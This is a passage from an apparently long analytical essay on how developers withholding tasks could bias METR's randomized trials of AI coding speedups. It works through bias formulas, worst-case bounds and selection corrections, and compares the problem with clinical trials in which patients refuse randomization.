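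But some of the missing tasks are probably old ones. If a developer would have worked through a 20-hour issue in 2021, leaving it out makes the result too low for old tasks as well. High-stakes tasks are also likely to be old, since somebody has to fix a serious security hole whether or not AI exists, so withholding them does not move the sample towards old tasks. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, which would help researchers tell the two kinds of missing task apart.

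The choice of target probably mattered little in early 2025. METR writes that developers in its trial from that period did not seem to change which tasks they did because they had AI. If the old and new tasks are the same, uplift is the same on both, and value uplift must equal it under the assumptions.

By the late-2025 trial, some developers were choosing tasks that suited their agents, and METR warned that time differences might no longer reflect differences in value. Comparing the two trials therefore mixes changes in AI with changes in what people use it for. Cunningham had raised this problem a month before METR published the later results.

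### Averaging per task, per hour or by importance

Researchers also have to decide how much each task on the list should count. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI affects them as follows. (The numbers are invented, and "importance" means how much of the harm from delay or failure would come from that work.)

| Work | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
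| Eight routine bug fixes | 1 | 0.5 | 30% |
| One tedious rewrite | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| One urgent security fix | 4 | 4 | 60% |

If every task counts equally, AI reduces the time by an average of 49%. If every hour of work without AI counts equally, the reduction is 69%, because the rewrite accounts for most of the hours. If tasks count in proportion to their importance, the reduction is only 24%, because AI saves no time on the security fix.

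Now suppose she withholds the rewrite because she expects AI to save so much time on it. She also withholds the security fix, because she can't risk a delay and wrongly believes AI will speed it up. Only the bug fixes remain, so all these averages give 50%. That is almost exactly right for the per-task average, too low for the per-hour average, and about twice the true importance-weighted average. The two tasks she withholds, out of ten, account for 75% of the hours and 70% of the importance.

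METR's main regression for the early-2025 trial is closest to the per-task average, which counts every task equally. A manager deciding how many developers to hire would care more about an average weighted by hours. For the pace of AI research, the importance of each task matters more, because a company could save thousands of hours on dashboards without getting any closer to a better model.

A per-hour average also depends on whether researchers count hours worked before AI or with AI. Suppose AI makes someone five times faster at some tasks and has no effect on the rest. If those tasks took a tenth of their hours before AI, uplift on old tasks is 8.7%. If they take a tenth of their hours with AI, uplift on new tasks is 40%.

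In Cunningham's model, tasks need no separate weight for importance when speedups are small. If people divide their time well, the last hour they spend on each kind of work adds the same value, since otherwise they would move that hour elsewhere. An hour saved by AI is then worth the same on any kind of work. But the model leaves out deadlines. Finishing an urgent security fix an hour early frees an hour for other work and also protects users an hour sooner, so a high-stakes task can deserve much more weight than its hours alone would give it.

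In the invented example, AI helps least with the most important task, but nobody has measured whether that is typical. Kwa thinks AI probably speeds up high-stakes coding less than low-stakes coding. In one model, Kwa assumes that if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times faster, it makes high-stakes coding only twice as fast. A trial could test this only if developers submitted their high-stakes tasks.

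## How far, and in which direction, does withholding bias the estimate?

Withholding biases the estimated speedup downward if AI speeds up the withheld tasks more than the submitted ones, and upward if it speeds them up less. The size of the bias depends on how many tasks are withheld and how much they differ from the rest. If developers withhold 30% of their tasks and are good at judging where AI helps, the estimate can be about half the real speedup. If they judge badly, or withhold only a few ordinary tasks, the bias may be very small.

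The quantity to estimate is AI's average effect across all tasks a developer could have submitted, weighted equally. Because METR's regression uses logarithms, the simplest measure of AI's effect on a task is the log saving, the natural logarithm of the speedup factor. A log saving of 0.30 means a speedup factor of 1.35, or 26% less time. Zero means AI makes no difference, and a negative number means it slows the work down.

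### The bias formula

Let p be the share of tasks that developers submit, S the average log saving on those tasks, and W the average log saving on the withheld ones. The average over all tasks is

A = pS + (1 − p)W.

The trial estimates S, so its bias is

S − A = −(1 − p)(W − S).

Suppose a developer submits 70% of her tasks, and the average log saving is 0.20 on those and 0.50 on the rest. The bias is the withheld share times the difference in savings, 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.09. The trial gives a speedup factor of 1.22, while the average across all her tasks is 1.34. A larger trial would not fix this, because adding ten times as many tasks from developers who withhold in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.22.

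In *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, Imai, King and Stuart (2008) derive the same expression for people in a study and people outside it. The error disappears if the study includes everyone, if the treatment works equally well on both groups, or if the researchers only want to estimate the effect for the people in the study. One example is a trial of breast cancer surgery in 237 women, all of whom had agreed to randomization and could travel for follow-up visits. They were an unusual group, but the results of such trials also held in a study of about 5,000 patients in ordinary medical practice.

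According to *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021), an unrepresentative sample biases the estimate only if some units are more likely to enter the study than others, the treatment effect varies between units, and the two are correlated. A developer who withholds tasks because they are tedious to write up causes no bias on average, unless AI helps unusually much or little with such tasks. When the correlation is strong, though, the review notes that an unrepresentative sample can cause a larger error in a trial than the lack of randomization causes in an observational study.

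### Withholding on expected uplift

A simple model shows how large the bias could be when developers withhold the tasks they most want AI for. Suppose a developer submits a task if z is less than a cutoff c and withholds it otherwise, where z is the number of standard deviations by which her expected uplift on the task exceeds her average expected uplift.

Let μ be the average real log saving over all her tasks, σ the standard deviation of the real savings, and ρ the correlation between her beliefs and the real savings. If her beliefs and the real savings are jointly normal, the expected real saving on a task with belief z is μ + ρσz.

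The share of tasks she submits is Φ(c), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of c. The average z on those tasks is −φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ(c) is the height of the curve at c. The bias is therefore

−ρσ × φ(c)/Φ(c).

If p = 0.7, she withholds the 30% of tasks with the highest expected uplift, c is 0.52, and φ(c)/Φ(c) is about 0.50. If the true average log saving is 0.30 and σ is 0.4, the speedup factor on about two-thirds of her tasks lies between 0.9 and 2.

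| Correlation ρ | Bias | Log saving in the trial | Speedup factor in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

If a participant's beliefs are nearly useless, withholding almost a third of her work hardly changes the estimate, but if they are good, the trial misses about half of the log saving.

The share of tasks withheld matters as much. With ρ at 0.8, the bias is only −0.03 if she withholds 4% of her tasks and −0.06 if she withholds 10%. If she withholds half, it is −0.26, and a real 26% reduction in time looks like a 4% reduction. METR also estimated a 4% reduction for the new developers in its late-2025 trial, but this doesn't show that they withheld tasks, because a real 4% reduction with no withholding would give the same estimate.

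Developers probably sort their tasks less neatly than the model assumes. Some will submit a task they would much rather do with AI, because they need ten tasks for the study or want to help the researchers. This weakens the link between how much they expect AI to help with a task and whether they submit it, which reduces the bias.

But the bell curve makes extreme savings almost impossible, such as those on the 20-hour issues that one developer expected AI to finish in two hours. A tenfold speedup is a log saving of 2.3, five standard deviations above the average in this example. Under a bell curve, only about one in 3.5 million tasks would have a saving that large. If developers regularly work on such issues, the bias could be much larger than in the table.

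### Do developers know where AI helps?

In the early-2025 trial, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it added 19%. This error doesn't show that ρ is near zero, in which case withholding would cause little bias. ρ depends on how well developers rank their tasks by how much AI helps, and they can rank them well while being far too optimistic about all of them.

On the log scale, the developers expected an average saving of 0.27, but the actual average was −0.17, an error of about 0.45. If they had overestimated every task by that amount, ρ would be 1, and the tasks they most wanted AI for would be the ones where it helped most. If they had guessed at random around the same average, ρ would be 0.

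The breakdown by forecast saving is more informative, since Becker and colleagues found no slowdown in roughly the third of tasks with the highest forecast savings. The average log saving was −0.17 over all the tasks and about zero in that third, so it must have been about −0.26 in the rest. If the developers had withheld the top third, the trial would have reported a slowdown of about 30% instead of 19%.

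In the threshold model, this pattern implies that ρσ is about 0.16. If σ is 0.4, ρ is about 0.4, halfway between the useless and the good beliefs in the table. This calculation is rough because it uses small groups of tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one such comparison. Still, it suggests that developers could be badly wrong about AI in general and yet withhold tasks whose absence biases the trial's estimate.

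It is unclear whether ρ has risen since. Developers have had more practice with AI, but the tools keep changing. In METR's early 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents had used agentic coding tools for an average of only seven months, which is little time to learn where the tools help.

Withholding depends on participants' most extreme beliefs about AI's benefits, which may also be their least reliable. METR reviewed survey responses from seven people who reported, on at least two questions, that the value of their work had increased tenfold or more. It could inspect public work in two cases, and was confident that both people were overstating the gain. It was suspicious of two more. In another case, it thought the person's agents were doing an impressive amount of work but doubted that the value had risen so much. It couldn't tell in the last two. These people were reporting value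 over a month, not time on a task, but if developers' most hopeful forecasts are similarly unreliable, some of the withheld tasks would have shown ordinary time savings.

### Withholding because of the stakes

When a developer withholds a task because it is too important, the direction of the bias is harder to guess. The same formula applies, but ρ is now the correlation between a task's importance and its real saving. If AI helps less with important tasks, ρ is negative and the trial overstates AI's average benefit.

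One reason to expect this is that important work has to meet a higher standard. In the early-2025 trial, three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. A developer can skip much of that checking on a throwaway script. According to a March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that AI agents had written for a popular coding benchmark and that had passed its automatic tests.

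Critical work also tends to go to the people who know that part of the project best, who may gain the least from AI. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on kinds of task they had done before. One developer explained that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case in old data, which the developers knew about but the model had no information on.

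But important tasks can also be unfamiliar. A developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Other important tasks are daunting, like some that the LessWrong developer withheld. People may also write better instructions for the AI, or try several agents, when the result matters.

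Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up low-stakes coding much more than high-stakes coding is a plausible judgement rather than a result.

If AI does help less with important tasks, the biases from the two motives for withholding can cancel out. Suppose a developer submits 70% of her tasks, with an average log saving of 0.30. She withholds 10% because she expects a large uplift, and AI would in fact double her speed on those, a log saving of about 0.70. She withholds the other 20% because the stakes are high, and AI would make no difference to them. The average over all her tasks is 0.28, so the trial's estimate of 0.30 is only slightly too high, despite missing 30% of her tasks.

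Many developers will weigh both expected uplift and importance when deciding which tasks to withhold. Suppose a developer gives the two equal weight, and they are uncorrelated. If importance is also uncorrelated with the real saving, it only adds noise to her choice. When expected uplift has a correlation of 0.8 with the real saving, her combined reason for withholding has a correlation of only 0.57 with it, and the bias in the earlier example shrinks from −0.16 to −0.11. If importance instead has a correlation of −0.3 with the real saving, the bias shrinks to −0.07.

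### Tasks or hours?

These calculations count every task equally, but a few very long tasks can matter much more if the goal is to estimate total time saved. Suppose a developer submits ten one-hour tasks that each take 6% less time with AI, and withholds one that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

| Average | Ten submitted tasks | All eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup factor from the average log saving, each task counting equally | 1.06 | 1.30 |
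| Total time without AI divided by total time with AI | 1.06 | 2.63 |

The withheld issue is only one of eleven, but it accounts for 20 of the 30 hours the work would take without AI. With AI, all eleven issues take 11.4 hours. The bias formula still works for the percentage of total time saved if p is the share of no-AI hours that comes from the issues she submits, which is one-third here. The trial's estimate is a 6% saving, while the true saving is 62%.

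An economist might use a third average, based on Hulten's theorem, which Cunningham and Whitfill discuss. This approximation weights each task's log saving by the time the task took before AI. In this example it gives a gain of about 47 hours' worth of work, more than the 30 hours the tasks would have taken without AI. The gain is this large because the approximation assumes that people do 1% more of a kind of task when it becomes 1% quicker, which a developer with only one such issue to fix can't do.

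The total-time figure also depends heavily on whether the developer is right about the long issue. If it would really take her ten hours with AI, the factor for total time drops from 2.63 to 1.55, and the factor for the log average drops from 1.30 to 1.13.

This is why METR's survey result is so hard to interpret. In the earlier invented case, developers withheld 4% of tasks, which made up 29% of the hours. If AI cuts the time for those tasks by 90% and the time for the rest by 6%, the average log change across all tasks corresponds to a 14% reduction in time, while total time falls by 31%. A trial that included only the submitted tasks would find a 6% reduction by either measure.

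### What the submitted tasks reveal

The only data on how AI's effect varied in the late-2025 trial come from tasks that developers submitted. TFD, who writes the blog The Floating Droid, used these data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) to see how plausible it is that selection hid a larger speedup. TFD fitted METR's type of regression to all the developers together and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI.

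TFD then split the tasks by the developers' own forecasts. Tasks took 12% less time with AI where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% less time otherwise. In the early-2025 trial, too, actual savings were somewhat larger where developers expected more.

Withholding does not move the estimate very far. If developers withheld 30% of their tasks, and AI would have cut the time for those by 12%, the average reduction over all tasks would be about 8% instead of the estimated 6%. If they withheld half, it would be 9%.

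Speedup varied more across developers than across tasks. TFD estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls noisy individual results towards the group average, and the largest speedup was 25%. In a deliberately high scenario, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers are missing, that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest speedup, and that the missing tasks have the extra saving found for tasks with large forecast gaps. This gives an overall speedup of about 20%.

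TFD doesn't present the 20% as a best guess and gives no confidence intervals for these results. METR's intervals for the two groups of developers included zero, so the difference between 5% and 12% could easily be due to chance. TFD also chose the 60-minute cutoff after trying other approaches, partly because it gave a larger difference. Task length may explain some of the difference too, because the 12% group contains only long tasks: a task that would take less than an hour by hand can't have a forecast saving of an hour.

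The larger problem is that withheld tasks may be unlike any in the sample, so the 20%, though high compared with what TFD could observe, is not an upper limit. Suppose the true average over all tasks were a speedup factor of 1.35. If 30% of tasks were missing, AI would have to make them about 2.4 times faster on average to bring the trial's result down to 6%. If 10% were missing, it would have to make them over 11 times faster, and if 4% were missing, about 400 times faster. Withholding could therefore hide a large average speedup per task only if developers withheld many tasks, but it could hide a large saving in total hours even if they withheld few.

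### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious approach is to calculate the full range of average effects consistent with the data. The ends of this range are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who developed the method. Researchers calculate them by setting the unknown average effect on the missing tasks to its lowest and then its highest possible value. They don't need to assume anything about why the tasks are missing, but they need to know what share is missing and the limits on the effect.

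Suppose AI at most doubles the time a task takes and never makes a task more than ten times faster. Given TFD's pooled estimate of 6% for the submitted tasks, the bounds on the time change over all tasks are as follows.

| Share of tasks withheld | AI doubles the time for all of them | AI makes all of them ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −3% | −14% |
| 10% | +1% | −25% |
| 30% | +18% | −52% |
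| 50% | +37% | −69% |

The bounds are narrow enough to be useful if 4% of tasks are missing, but if 30% are missing, they run from a clear slowdown to a halving of the time. Allowing for chance error in the 6% would widen them further. METR did not count the withheld tasks, so it can't say which row applies.

The range narrows a great deal if we also assume that AI helps, on average, at least as much with the withheld tasks as with the submitted ones. The first column then becomes −6% in every row. METR relies on this assumption when it calls its estimate a likely lower bound.

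### Corrections that model the choice

Researchers can also try to estimate the bias and subtract it. James Heckman developed the best-known method in the 1970s. It uses one equation for whether an observation enters the data and another for the outcome, and allows the unobserved influences on the two to be correlated. The threshold model above is a simple version, in which φ(c)/Φ(c) is the correction term that Heckman's method adds to the regression.

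To use it well, researchers need something that changes how many tasks people submit without changing how much AI helps. Pay might work. Suppose a trial randomly offers some developers a high rate and others a low one. Developers on the high rate submit 90% of their tasks, with an average log saving of 0.238, while those on the low rate submit 70%, with an average of 0.141.

The correction term is 0.195 for the first group and 0.497 for the second, a rise of 0.302. The log saving falls by 0.097 from the first group to the second, so ρσ is 0.097 / 0.302, or 0.32. Adding 0.32 × 0.195 to the first group's log saving gives 0.30, the true average over all tasks in the earlier example.

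This works only if the bell-curve assumption is right, because the method has to extrapolate to tasks that nobody submits at either pay rate, which could include most of the 20-hour issues. The pay rate must also have no effect on how people work. Becker and colleagues expected roughly this, since they thought hourly pay would have little effect on developers' behaviour beyond encouraging them to take part, but they did not test it.

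METR could not apply this correction to its existing data. Its pay cut between the two trials doesn't help, because the AI tools and most of the developers changed as well. It also had no record of the tasks developers left out, so it couldn't calculate the share they submitted. Even with random pay rates and a full record, a trial of about 800 tasks would be too small for a reliable correction, because each group's estimate would have a margin of error larger than the 0.097 difference between the two estimates.

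*A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) offers a method that avoids modelling the choice in detail. Researchers first correct for the differences they can observe between the sample and the target population, then ask how much the unobserved differences would have to matter to change the conclusion.

One example is a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre, where about half the workers volunteered and the firm randomized among the eligible volunteers. The volunteers had longer commutes, 112 minutes a day compared with 97 for all eligible workers, and were more likely to have children. Correcting for the observed differences raised the estimated gain in job performance slightly, from 0.271 to 0.289. One might have expected the correction to lower it, because people who volunteer may be the ones who benefit most, which would make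 the trial's result too high for everyone else. If unobserved differences caused as much bias again in the same direction, the gain would be 0.309. The gain would be zero only if they caused a bias many times larger in the opposite direction.

In an AI trial, the developers' forecasts would be an obvious factor to correct for, but researchers would need the average forecast over all of a developer's tasks, including the withheld ones. Andrews and Oster show that if the same mix of observed and unobserved factors drives both selection and the treatment effect, the bias from the observed factors is a lower bound on the size of the total bias. That condition could hold for expected uplift, but not if stakes have the opposite effect. Their approximation also assumes that selection is fairly weak, which may be wrong if developers never submit certain kinds of task.

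### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its late-2025 result is likely a lower bound on AI's real effect on these developers, because it is missing the tasks and people with high expected uplift. This follows only if real uplift tends to be higher where expected uplift is higher. The forecasts in both trials are weak evidence that it is. METR's argument also leaves out tasks that developers withheld because of the stakes. If there were many of these, and AI would have helped little with them, the estimate could be too high.

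METR also thinks that it lost the developers who were most optimistic about AI, and these may be the ones who use it best. The early-2025 trial offers only shaky evidence for this. At first, only one developer had reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and the combined effect for the two was about zero. That is still better than the 19% slowdown for the whole group, but it is based on only two people.

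Several of the trial's other problems, including attrition among AI-disallowed tasks, could also make AI look worse. Developers who switch to other work while an agent runs may count some of that time towards the AI task. The trial measures one issue at a time, so it may miss gains from running several agents at once. Differences in quality could bias the estimate in either direction, since METR doesn't say whether the AI-assisted work was better or worse.

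Transcripts of AI use have the opposite selection problem, because they cover only work for which people chose to use AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Deng compared that estimate with the time the staff spent. The speedup factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across people. Deng treats them as soft upper bounds, partly because the model tended to overestimate the time without AI and partly because some of the work was not worth much. Of eight pull requests sampled from one person, three and a half were work that person would not have done without AI.

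The trial and the transcripts cover different people, so they don't give lower and upper bounds on the same speedup. Even for the same people, the range would be too wide to settle much. The trial's estimate is also uncertain as a lower bound. METR's intervals for both groups of developers extend to a 9% slowdown, so even if selection can only lower the estimated speedup, chance could have pushed the estimate above the true effect.

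METR is probably right that withholding made the average time saving per task look too small. The case for an underestimate is weaker if the aim is to measure AI's effect on the value of the developers' work, because some of the missing tasks may be Cadillac tasks and some may be important ones where AI helps little.

Withholding is also unlikely to explain all of the difference between this trial and much higher estimates. Kwa argues that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026, although others at METR disagree. If 30% of tasks were missing from METR's trial, AI would have to make those tasks almost nine times faster on average to raise the pooled speedup factor from 1.06 to 2. Anthropic's researchers also had newer models and did different work, which could explain much of the gap.

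## What have clinical trials learned from patients who refuse randomization?

Clinical researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because patients who want a particular treatment often refuse to be randomized. In many trials, more than half refuse. On average, treatments seem to work about as well for patients who choose them as for patients who accept random assignment, and patients who get the treatment they wanted do slightly better than those who don't. But results vary a lot between trials, and a patient's choice of treatment differs from a developer's choice of which tasks to submit.

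*The effects of participants' and professionals' preferences in randomised controlled trials* (King, Nazareth and colleagues, 2005) describes an extreme case in which German researchers asked women with early breast cancer to be randomly assigned to have either the whole breast or only the tumour removed. Only 6% agreed, and the researchers did not analyse their results.

Patients who refuse randomization are like withheld tasks in that both are left out of the randomized comparison. But researchers know who the patients are, so they can count them, ask why they refused and follow their progress.

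### Trial designs that allow for preferences

Olschewski and Scheurlen proposed the **comprehensive cohort study** in 1985, for a trial of breast-preserving surgery. In this design, researchers invite every eligible patient and ask whether they will accept random assignment. They randomize those who agree, let the others choose a treatment, and follow everyone in the same way.

Comparing the randomized groups gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect on people who accept randomization. Researchers also learn how many people refused, who they were and how they fared with the treatment they chose. But they can't learn how those people would have fared with the other treatment, because everyone who insisted on surgery had it. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that everyone have some chance of receiving each treatment. Comparing people who chose surgery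 with people who chose drugs doesn't solve the problem, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

Another version accommodates doctors' preferences rather than patients'. The doctor randomizes only the patients for whom neither treatment seems clearly better, and picks the treatment for the rest.

Brewin and Bradley's **partly randomized preference trial**, from 1989, produces the same groups, and many researchers treat the two designs as one, but the order of the questions differs. In Brewin and Bradley's design, researchers first explain both treatments and ask patients whether they strongly prefer one. Patients with a strong preference get the treatment they want, and the researchers ask only the others to accept randomization.

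Bradley-Gilbride and Bradley (2010), in *Partially Randomized Preference Trial Design*, argue that when a new treatment is available only inside the trial, asking for consent to randomization first can bias the results. Patients who badly want the new treatment may agree because it is their only chance of getting it, and about half of them will then get the standard treatment. If they are disappointed and put less effort into it, the new treatment will look better than it is, whereas if they drop out, the standard treatment may look better than it is.

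A 1993 trial of medical and surgical abortion offered a choice only to women who had refused randomization, and many later trials copied this design. Stengel, Sehouli and Porzsolt reviewed 22 trials in *Lacking evidence for patient preference effects in clinical trials* and found that only four followed Brewin and Bradley's original format.

**Two-stage designs** randomize patients twice. The first randomization determines whether a patient can choose a treatment, and the second assigns treatments to those who can't. In Wennberg's version, every patient in the choice group picks a treatment, while in Rücker's, patients in that group who have no strong preference are also randomly assigned one.

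The first coin flip makes the two halves alike, which lets researchers work out something that a comprehensive cohort can't show. Suppose 60% of the choosing half pick surgery and 40% pick drugs, and the average health scores are as follows. (The numbers are invented, and higher is better.)

| | Score with surgery | Score with drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who chose the treatment | 70 | 65 |
| Patients who had to accept the treatment | 64 | 56 |

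About 60% of the assigned half would also have picked surgery. If those people average 70 with surgery, the other 40% must average 55 for the overall surgery average to be 64. By the same reasoning, people who would have picked surgery average 50 with drugs. Surgery is therefore 20 points better than drugs for people who want surgery, and 10 points worse for people who want drugs. An ordinary trial would show only the average advantage of 8 points.

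This calculation assumes that a treatment works equally well whether patients chose it or were randomly assigned it, and that nobody leaves after the first randomization. The second assumption often fails. In a trial of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, 30% of the women in the half who were to be assigned a treatment refused to continue, compared with 4% in the half who could choose. King and colleagues concluded that two-stage designs seemed only to postpone refusal. People with very strong preferences may also refuse the first randomization.

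In 1979, Zelen suggested randomizing patients before asking for their consent. In his original version, patients never learned about the randomization, which led to ethical objections. In a later version, researchers tell all patients their assigned treatment and let them switch. The analysis keeps patients who switch in their assigned group, so it estimates the effect of being offered a treatment, averaged over almost everyone eligible.

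Switching makes this effect smaller than the effect of the treatment itself. If a treatment adds 10 points for everyone and a fifth of each group switch, the groups' averages will differ by only 6 points. King and colleagues advise against this version because it is more complicated than a comprehensive cohort, raises ethical doubts and has no compensating advantage.

Torgerson and colleagues proposed a much smaller change in 1996. Researchers **record which treatment each patient prefers**, and ideally how strongly, then randomize everyone who agrees. Because chance decides which of the patients who want surgery get it, researchers can fairly test whether surgery works better for people who wanted it. This test requires a large trial because it compares effects between subgroups. The design also provides no information about people who refuse to take part, and Bradley-Gilbride and Bradley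 object that these may be the people with the strongest preferences.

### How many patients refuse, and are they different?

King and colleagues reviewed 34 trials that took account of preferences, 25 of which were comprehensive cohorts. In those 25, the share of patients who accepted randomization ranged from 26% to 88%. The share could differ widely even between trials of similar treatments.

| Treatments compared | Accepted in one trial | Accepted in another |
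|---|---|---|
| X-ray or no X-ray for back pain | 26% | 88% |
| Day hospital or inpatient care for addiction | 33% | 67% |
| Medical or surgical abortion | 54% | 83% |

The treatments alone can't explain these gaps. The patients also differed, and researchers may have presented the choice differently. The share of developers who withhold tasks may depend just as much on how they are recruited and what they are told.

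*Partially randomised patient preference trials as an alternative design* (Wasmann, Wijsman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 44 newer trials with 24,873 patients in total. In 26 of these trials, more than half of the participants refused randomization.

Both reviews checked whether patients who refused differed from those who agreed. If there were no real differences, about 5% of comparisons would be statistically significant by chance.

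| Share of comparisons that were significant | King and colleagues | Wasmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education and other social characteristics | 15 of 86 (17%) | 38 of 161 (24%) |
| Health | 28 of 257 (11%) | 36 of 220 (16%) |

Where the groups differed, patients with a preference tended to be better educated and were more often white and employed. Wasmann and colleagues also found that these patients were more likely to have already had one of the treatments. The equivalent in an uplift trial would be a developer who already uses AI every day.

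The health differences had no consistent direction. Patients with a preference were sicker in seven of the newer trials and healthier in ten, with no clear pattern in another three. Someone planning a trial therefore can't assume that refusers will be sicker or healthier than other patients.

These counts don't show how large the differences were, and they cover only characteristics that researchers recorded. They also don't show whether refusal biased the results, which depends partly on whether the treatment works differently for the people who refused.

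### Does the treatment work differently for people who choose it?

In 14 of King's comprehensive cohorts, researchers estimated the treatment's effect separately among randomized patients and among those who chose their treatment. The two estimates were broadly similar in 11 trials and differed in the other three. Stengel and colleagues found no obvious overall difference in their 22 trials, which had 8,829 patients and came from roughly the same period.

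One of King's exceptions shows why results from patients who choose for themselves are hard to interpret. When patients with back pain were randomly assigned to have an X-ray or not, the X-ray made no difference to their disability. Among patients who chose for themselves, those who had an X-ray were more disabled a year later and had seen their doctor more often. The X-rays are unlikely to have caused the extra disability, and the patients who asked for one probably had worse backs or were more worried about them.

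Stengel and colleagues report a similar case in which the treatment appeared to help. Women who chose to give birth in water had a first stage of labour almost four hours shorter than women who chose to give birth on land, though this estimate was very uncertain. The difference did not appear among women who were assigned to water or land at random.

Because of this kind of confounding, similar results in the two groups are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a treatment works twice as well for people who refuse randomization, but the refusers who choose it are sicker than those who choose the alternative. These two differences could cancel out, making the refusers' results match the randomized patients' results.

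Wasmann and colleagues could calculate comparable effects for only 20 of their 44 trials. They measured effects in standard deviations of each trial's main outcome, a scale on which researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. On average, the treatment effect differed by 0.093 standard deviations between patients who chose their treatment and those who were randomized, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.178 to 0.364. They concluded that patients' preferences did not influence the main outcome, and that letting patients choose makes a trial more representative without making it less reliable.

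The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The interval is consistent with no difference, but also with one of 0.36, which would be larger than the effect of many treatments. Only two of the 20 trials found a significant difference, but they were the two largest, with about 3,600 and 11,400 patients. Both tested acupuncture, one for osteoarthritis and the other for back pain, and both found a greater benefit among patients who had chosen. Some of the smaller trials may have missed differences of the same size.

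A typical trial can also have substantial bias even when the average difference is near zero. If refusal made half of all trials overestimate an effect by 0.4 and the other half underestimate it by the same amount, the errors would average to zero. In Wasmann's data, the difference was larger than 0.2 in seven of the 20 trials, though chance alone can produce gaps of that size in small trials.

Adjusting for differences between patients seems to bring the average difference closer to zero. It was 0.228 in the 18 trials with unadjusted results and −0.026 in the seven with adjusted ones. These are partly different trials, so the adjustment may not account for the whole change.

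### Does getting the preferred treatment change the outcome?

If patients do better simply because they got the treatment they wanted, a trial's result depends partly on how many participants were assigned the one they wanted. Thirteen of King's comprehensive cohorts compared patients who chose a treatment with patients who were randomly assigned to it. Eight found no significant difference, while patients who chose did better in three and worse in two.

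Bradley-Gilbride and Bradley think King and colleagues compared the wrong groups. In a well-run partly randomized trial, patients with strong preferences have already left the randomized groups, so those who remain have little reason to be disappointed. A better test would compare those groups with the randomized groups of an ordinary trial, where some patients badly want the new treatment and don't get it.

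Trials of Torgerson's kind offer another way to test this, because they record people's preferences and then randomize them regardless. The Preference Collaborative Review Group (2008), in *Patients' preferences within randomised trials*, found 17 such trials and obtained individual patients' data from 11. In the median trial, 56% of participants preferred one of the treatments, even though they had agreed to be randomized.

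The group pooled the eight trials that dealt with back, neck and shoulder pain, which had 1,594 patients between them.

| Comparison | Difference in improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Got their preference, compared with patients who had none | 0.162 | 0.011 to 0.314 |
| Didn't get their preference, compared with patients who had none | 0.011 | −0.142 to 0.164 |
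| Got their preference, compared with those who didn't | 0.152 | −0.035 to 0.339 |

Patients who were randomized to the treatment they didn't want did about as well as those who had no preference, so there is no sign here that disappointment made patients worse. The last row is the fairest comparison because chance alone decided which patients got the treatment they preferred, but its interval includes zero.

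A more precise estimate comes from 23 trials of Torgerson's kind or the two-stage kind, including those eight. Patients who got the treatment they preferred did better by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.10 to 0.26). The effect was larger for mental health (0.23) than for pain and disability (0.09). The average leaves out four weight-loss trials in which getting the preferred programme did not help. In one of them, people who got the diet they wanted lost less weight.

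An effect of 0.18 is small, but it implies that the treatment effect differs by twice as much between people with opposite preferences. Suppose surgery beats drugs by 0.28 among people who prefer surgery, and drugs beat surgery by 0.08 among people who prefer drugs. Getting the preferred treatment improves outcomes by 0.18 on average across the two groups, but the effect of surgery differs between them by 0.36. A trial that lost all the patients who preferred surgery could therefore noticeably underestimate surgery's average effect.

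Patients may benefit because they try harder with a treatment they like, or because they have some idea of what will work for them. These trials can't separate the two explanations. Most of the trials also recorded only which treatment a patient preferred, so they can't show whether people with strong preferences benefit more than people with weak ones.

Researchers also worried that patients who were assigned a treatment they didn't want would drop out or switch. King and colleagues found no difference in dropout between randomized patients and those who chose their treatment. In Wasmann's newer trials, 16.1% of randomized patients dropped out and 14.5% switched treatments, compared with 13.3% and 6.3% of those who chose.

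In the pain trials, though, the Preference Collaborative Review Group found that patients assigned the treatment they didn't want were more likely to return their first follow-up questionnaire than patients with no preference. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial, by contrast, were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI. Filling in a questionnaire is much less work than finishing a programming task without AI, so the pain trials are poor evidence about attrition in uplift trials.

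### From patients to tasks

A patient usually makes one decision about their own treatment, often without knowing much about how well each option would work for them. King and colleagues describe a preference as a mixture of what people expect from a treatment and what they value. Someone may refuse surgery because they fear the operation or can't travel to the hospital, and neither reason has much to do with whether surgery would work. If most refusals are like this, refusers will benefit from the treatment about as much as everyone else.

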